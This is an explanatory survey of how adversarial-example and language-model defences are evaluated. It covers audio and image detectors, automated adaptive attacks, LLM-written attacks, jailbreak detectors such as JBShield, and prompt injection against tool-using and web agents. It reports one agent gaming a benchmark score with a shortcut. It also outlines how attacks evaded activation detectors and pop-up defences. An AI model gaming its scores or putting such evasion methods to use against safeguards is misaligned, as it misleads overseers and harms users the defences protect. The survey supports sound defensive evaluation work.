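After run 2 the detector looks perfect, but the adaptive attack has done worse than the static one. In run 3 the attack fails even without a bound on the perturbation, when success is always possible, so the attack must be broken. Run 4 shows that the loss, the optimiser and the decoding work, so the evaluator checks the filter. She changes one input sample and sees the output change 40 samples later. At 16,000 samples per second, 40 samples is half a cycle of a 200 Hz tone, so treating the filter as the identity gives a gradient with the wrong sign at that frequency. Moving the gradient 40 samples earlier fixes the attack.

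With the bound restored, the success rate levels off between 4,000 and 8,000 steps, and restarts add little. A score-based attack then succeeds on nine recordings, all among the 86 that the original attack had already broken. The other 14 may be robust at this bound, or a better attack may still break them. Without the bound, the original attack needed a distortion between 210 and 390 on these 14, so a modest improvement could bring some of them under the bound of 200. The evaluator can report a success rate of 86% for the original attack, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 92%, and should describe the detector as weak at this bound.

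### What to report

If an attack has a distortion bound, the evaluation should state the bound and the success rate. If it has no bound, the evaluation should report the median distortion and compare it with the distortion needed without the defence. For a detector, a success rate means little without the threshold and its false positive rate, since a detector that rejects every input would stop every attack. A receiver operating characteristic curve lets readers choose their own trade-off between detection and false positives.

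An evaluation that uses several attacks should count an input as broken if any of them succeeds on it. Suppose one attack breaks the first 50 of 100 images and another breaks the remaining 50. Separate results suggest that the defence keeps 50% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both attacks breaks all 100 images. If the defence has several configurations, the evaluation should also report the attack's success rate for each one, because an average of 90% over three prefix lengths could mean 100%, 100% and 70%.

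A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness when it was tried on fewer inputs. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each independently chosen input, it fails 100 times in a row with probability $(1-p)^{100}$. This equals 5% when $p$ is 2.95%, so 100 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. With 50 recordings, the number used for each dataset in the original temporal dependency tests, the limit is about 6%. These limits apply only to the attack that was run, and a better attack could have a much higher success rate.

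Readers also need to know how hard the evaluator tried, including the number of steps, restarts and random draws, the computing time, how the evaluator chose the settings, and which attacks failed. Tramèr and colleagues describe their unsuccessful attempts because earlier papers had usually shown only the final attack, which taught readers little about how to find one. Readers need the code and trained models too. Carlini and colleagues report that when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined the 2018 conference defences, reimplementing them took five times as long as evaluating their security. The released code must also match the published experiments. SABRE's designers gave conflicting accounts of whether their original code included rounding, so nobody else could tell which defence they had tested.

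### Attackers who do not compute gradients

All this effort may seem excessive if real attackers never have access to the model. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* is the best-known statement of this objection. Apruzzese and colleagues, who wrote it, came from industry and universities and could not identify anyone who had used gradients in a real-world attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already called it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed systems.

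*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors have drawbacks that outweigh the little protection they give. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients, and the system isn't designed to answer their queries. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely, as they could with the pixels of an image. The paper considers simple, blind changes to the traffic the most practical attack.

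This is a good argument against buying an expensive defence, but it doesn't make an inflated robustness figure correct. A designer who reports 90% accuracy under PGD is making a claim about white-box attackers, and only a strong white-box attack can test it. Carlini and colleagues also give reasons for worst-case testing that apply even when there is no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a search for the worst case may find one.

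Hiding the gradients also does not stop an attacker from finding the same adversarial examples by other means. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tests random changes and keeps the best, whereas the paper's own attack uses gradients to choose which changes to test. It assumes that the rest of the attack would stay the same. Such a search would normally need more trials, but k-Winners-Take-All shows that gradients can be less useful than random trials. Adversarial recordings that transfer to unknown speech recognisers require no queries to those recognisers.

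The lack of known gradient attacks is also weak evidence that none will appear in the future. Attackers have no reason to compute gradients while simpler methods work, but a defence that stops those methods gives them a reason. Keeping the model secret is a poor safeguard. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and attackers can't extract it through queries. A random seed can meet both conditions, but a trained model is hard to replace.

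A designer who expects only weaker attackers can say so and test the defence against them. Carlini and colleagues agree that a spam filter whose model is hidden should be evaluated differently from a self-driving car's vision system. But the test must include everything those weaker attackers can do, and the usual distortion bound may exclude much of it. Someone disguising malware, for example, can make large changes as long as the program still works. If the malware detector's model is hidden, the standard white-box test assumes the attacker knows more than they do and also limits their changes too tightly.

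## Automated adaptive evaluation and the testing of language-model defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen attacks that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs careful tuning. Yet their attacks reuse a fairly small set of methods, such as a better loss, a substitute for a missing gradient, or more steps. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) turns these methods into a search space, which its tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, searches for the combination that works best against a given defence.

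### Searching through known attacks

The tool picks one of eight attack algorithms, including PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and attacks that need no gradient, and chooses its settings. It also picks a loss, which can be targeted or untargeted, use logits or probabilities, or match the logits of a clean image. It can change the network by removing a layer, or by applying BPDA with the identity or a small trained network as the stand-in. The tool uses the changed network only to generate candidate adversarial examples, and tests each one on the original model.

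The search works in stages because trying every combination would take far too long. It first runs a default attack with each possible change to the network and keeps the change that helps most. It then builds a sequence of three attacks, choosing each later attack using only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. To choose each attack, it tries 64 configurations on 100 images, using the results so far to decide which settings to try next. It then tests the best 16 on 200 images and the best 4 of those on 400, and keeps the best one. Choosing one attack this way takes at most 11,200 attacks on single images, whereas running all 64 configurations on 400 images would take 25,600.

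Yao and colleagues tested 24 defended CIFAR-10 models and compared the results with those of AutoAttack, to which they added BPDA. The table gives the remaining accuracy for some of these models.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Input transformations of Guo and colleagues | 22.3% | 12.1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 19.8% | 11.1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 64.9% | 63.6% |
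| The same, with up to 30 seconds per image for each attack | 64.9% | 17.7% |
| Detector of Stutz and colleagues | 77.6% | 39.5% |
| The same, with eight attacks in the sequence | 77.6% | 26.9% |
| Detector of Hu and colleagues | 6.3% | 3.1% |

The tool found clearly stronger attacks on 10 of the 24 models and similar ones on the other 14, usually in less time. On five leading adversarially trained models, its results were within 0.1 percentage points of AutoAttack's. These models have no unusual component to work around, so standard attacks already suit them.

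The hand-made attacks of Tramèr and colleagues did better than the tool on two defences. They reduced the accuracy of Hu and colleagues' detector to 0%, compared with 3.1% for the tool, and that of a version of k-Winners-Take-All to 0.16%. When Yao and colleagues removed the method behind the k-Winners-Take-All attack from the search space, the tool found a substitute that reduced accuracy to 2.3%.

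Measured robustness also depends on the computing budget. The adversarially trained version of k-Winners-Take-All looked robust when each attack had at most 3 seconds per image. With 30 seconds, its accuracy fell to 17.7%, but the final attack took 38 hours on one graphics card instead of less than two.

Yao and colleagues say that full automation cannot produce truly new attacks, and they expect experts to keep supplying new components. For example, no combination of the tool's losses would defeat the temporal dependency detector, because an attack on it needs a loss term for the transcript of a prefix. The 2020 claim therefore applies much more to inventing an attack than to tuning one.

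### Language models that write attacks

Adaptive AutoAttack needs a working model and a list of components. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can carry out the whole attack from a defence's published code. They searched 612,495 papers, selected 211 defences with public code, and managed to run 46 of them. These 46 gave 51 implementations, because some papers describe several defences and some defences have more than one implementation. The benchmark also includes 24 tidy versions of known defences from a self-study course.

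The language model receives the code, a distortion bound and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed versions of the images. The evaluators then run the defence on them, so a false claim of success doesn't count. They consider a defence broken when its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on clean images. This criterion is lenient, since a drop from 90% to 44% counts even if an expert could reduce accuracy to 0%.

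General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works in four steps: run the defence, make it differentiable, check that a single gradient step helps, and extend this to PGD. On the 51 real implementations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed these steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 defences respectively. Most failures came before there was a usable gradient. In one case, the model replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the input pixels, which is nonzero but gives no useful direction. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

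Carlini and colleagues reported higher scores in the conference version of July 2025, which adds Claude Opus 4 and a combination of several agents.

| Attacker | Tidy versions broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

I found no scores for models released in 2026. Language models have improved a great deal since these tests, so 37% is a poor guide to what current models can do.

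In newer work on a related task, *Claudini* (2026) gives agents such as Claude Code more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models and a fixed computing budget, and has them try to write a better method. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safety model from OpenAI, the best new method succeeded on up to 80% of test queries, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

One of the agents, running GPT-5.5, found a shortcut in only eight attempts. It lowered the benchmark's loss by choosing a convenient starting input, without improving the attack algorithm. The researchers excluded the result and told the agent not to use the shortcut. An automated search can exploit gaps between its score and the real goal, so someone still has to check whether a better score reflects a better attack.

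### What changes when the input is text

A prompt consists of tokens, and there is no small step from one token to another, so PGD doesn't apply directly. Some white-box attacks use gradients to rank possible replacements, but they still run the model on the candidates to choose among them. Many commercial models provide no gradients. A detector may also read the generated answer, which poses the same problem as decoded speech. In these cases, the attacker uses search instead of gradient descent, proposing changes to the prompt, running the defended system, scoring the results and continuing from the best candidates. The proposals can come from a person, a random procedure or another language model.

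Usually there is no distortion bound either, because an adversarial prompt doesn't have to resemble an original. The evaluation instead limits which text the attacker controls and how many queries or steps they may use, and a success rate means little unless these limits are reported with it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks the safeguards of four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to defeat each one reliably.

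Repeated attempts can greatly increase an attack's success rate. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The reported 63.0% suggests that some targets resist far better than others.

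The rest of the method carries over. The attacker should know how the defence works, the attack's objective should cover the model and any detector together, and the final test should run on the complete system. Nasr and colleagues followed these principles with gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, random search and human attackers. According to Narisetty and colleagues, most of the twelve defences fell at success rates above 90%, including two commercial-style filters and a model trained to resist injected instructions, and human attackers reached 100%. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight of the defences they tested, which were meant to protect agents from instructions hidden in the material they read.

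### Detectors that read internal activations

Some defences look for signs of an attack in the model's internal activations. JBShield, for example, measures one signal associated with harmful content and another associated with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. It flags a prompt only if both signals exceed their thresholds. Its designers reported that, in some settings, none of their adaptive attacks succeeded. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked it with full access to the detector and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using 100 harmful requests and at most 600 search steps for each.

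An attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse succeeded on 6.1% of the prompts it produced, because the JBShield detector caught nearly all of them. Adding a term to suppress the harmful-content signal raised the success rate to 53.4%. The jailbreak signal stayed above its threshold every time, but JBShield flags a prompt only when it detects both signals, so suppressing one was enough to avoid detection.

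The published rates exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate. An attack on the harmful-content signal alone succeeded on 50% of 94 candidates, and the combined attack succeeded on 53.4% of 88. Each attack therefore succeeded on 47 of the original 100 requests. The detector term was essential, but adding the refusal term to it brought no benefit in these counts.

Derya and Sunar, who work at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, then proposed a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification. It compares the model's activations with a "refusal direction" at three layers and five token positions, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. The detector measures how far these numbers lie from those of ordinary harmless prompts and ordinary harmful ones, allowing for the usual spread and correlations, and uses the smaller distance:

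$$M(x) = \min\big(d_{\text{harmless}}(x),\; d_{\text{harmful}}(x)\big).$$

It rejects a prompt when $M(x)$ is too large. An ordinary harmful request can therefore pass, and the model itself must then refuse it. The new detector caught all 164 of the adversarial prompts made against JBShield. Derya and Sunar's best adaptive attack on it succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and used about 13 times as many steps.

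This is weak evidence of robustness. The detector missed 21 of 50 prompts (42%) made with PAIR, an older attack that doesn't take the detector into account. Derya and Sunar report only detection rates for this test, but if at least four of the missed prompts also produced an unsafe answer, PAIR did better than the adaptive attack.

The attack's loss also seems to contain an error. Minimising the loss as printed favours a large distance from harmless prompts, but evading the detector requires a small one. If the code uses the same loss, the evasion term worked against the attack. That would fit the tuning results, in which the smallest of five weights on this term worked best. Derya and Sunar plan to release their code after peer review, so outsiders can't check this yet.

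### Defences outside the model

Agents that use tools face a different threat, called prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent reads. An out-of-band defence puts a separate program between the agent and its tools. This program permits or blocks each action according to a policy, without trying to recognise the planted instructions.

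Failed attacks on language-model defences are harder to interpret than failed attacks on image defences. An image attack without a distortion bound always has a solution, but if the policy blocks every harmful action, no prompt can succeed. A failed attack may therefore mean that the defence is secure, or that the attacker missed a way to cause harm through permitted actions.

Narisetty and colleagues tested one such defence, Progent, which uses a language model to write and update the policy and ordinary code to enforce it. They ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three groups of tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. The attacker knew the defence but used only one hand-written template, aimed at the model that updates the policy, with no automated search. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three runs.

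| Tasks | No defence | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent resisted the adaptive attack in this test, but that attack did worse than the static one on the Slack tasks. Narisetty and colleagues think that disguising the instruction from the policy model also made the agent less likely to follow it. An attacker could use whichever attack works better for each group of tasks, which gives a mean success rate of 4.8% instead of 2.6%. The workspace tasks don't show whether the defence works, because the attack never succeeded on them even when Progent was absent. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

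Narisetty and colleagues call their result preliminary and say it may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. *AgentDyn* (2026) similarly attributes the low success rates of its hand-made adaptive attacks to attack methods having fallen behind. These attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on GPT-5-mini, 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% on GPT-5.1.

Language models can also act as attackers. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) set Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against one another and themselves, with five attempts per scenario for each pairing. The attacker won 108 of 945 contests (11.4%), but success varied widely between scenarios. In a repeat with 60 contests per defender, attackers extracted a secret from Opus 30 times and from Gemini 3 times. When attackers instead falsely claimed authority, they succeeded 26 times against Gemini and never against Opus.

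### Web agents and visual prompt injection

Some agents operate websites by looking at screenshots, so an attacker can plant instructions in what the page displays. Zhang and colleagues at the University of Utah built 360 pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups whose buttons lead to a harmful sign-in page, permission page or download. They tested ten defences for agents that see only screenshots and eleven for agents that also receive a list of the page's interactive elements.

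The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its weights. An 8-billion-parameter language model revised the pop-up after each failure, with at most ten attempts per page and defence. Zhang and colleagues then tested the selected page in three new runs.

The adaptive attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on screenshot-only agents and 91.99% on the others. But most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pop-ups, which succeeded 78% and 81% of the time when averaged over the same defences. The adaptive attacks made the most difference against the few defences that had stopped a substantial share of fixed attacks.

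| Defence | Agent sees | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots | Screenshot only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | Screenshot only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | Screenshot and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| In-context defence, which shows the agent examples of caution | Screenshot only | 36.9% | 69.8% |

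SnapGuard's initial success came almost entirely from a check of the page's visual complexity. Visual complexity had little to do with the threat, so ten attempts were enough to get around the check on most pages.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages. The fixed attack's success rate fell to 0%, but the detector now flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other. They report no new adaptive attack against the retrained detector, so the 0% applies only to the fixed attack.

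### Who runs the evaluation

Designers are well placed to attack their own defence because they understand it and have working code, which outsiders often lack. Carlini and colleagues could not run 165 of the 211 defences they had selected for their benchmark, despite usually spending a few hours on each. For many defences, the designers' evaluation may be the only one anyone runs.

But designers also have a reason to stop once their attacks fail. Derya and Sunar's paper allows an unusual comparison because they attacked both another team's defence, JBShield, and their own detector. They tried three losses against JBShield in more than a dozen settings, using each failure to improve the next attack. Against their own detector, they tried two losses and used 20 requests to choose the weight on the evasion term from five values. JBShield's designers had not described their own adaptive attack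 in detail or released its code, so Derya and Sunar could not determine why that attack had failed.

Outside evaluators have biases too. A broken defence makes a better paper than a failed attack, so they are less likely to publish their failed attacks. They may also test a weaker version of the defence. Zhang and colleagues replaced the model inside DeAction with a different one, and Narisetty and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to write Progent's policies where its designers had used GPT-4o. Carlini and colleagues warn that their benchmark may use poor settings for some defences, so a successful attack there doesn't prove that the original defence is broken.

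An outside evaluator can also have an interest in the result. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent. Their adaptive result of 2.6% is within the 0.5% to 4.2% range that Progent's designers found with their own adaptive attacks. This agreement makes a simple error in either test less likely, but neither result shows how Progent would fare against an attack optimised by automated search.

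Automated tools could make designers' own evaluations more reliable, because an automated search uses its whole budget whether or not the early results look good. Stutz and colleagues attacked their own detector carefully, and their best combination of attacks reduced its accuracy to 31.6%. Yao and colleagues' tool was less effective when limited to a sequence of three attacks, which left accuracy at 39.5%. It reduced accuracy to 26.9% with a sequence of eight, after an 11-hour search on a single graphics card.
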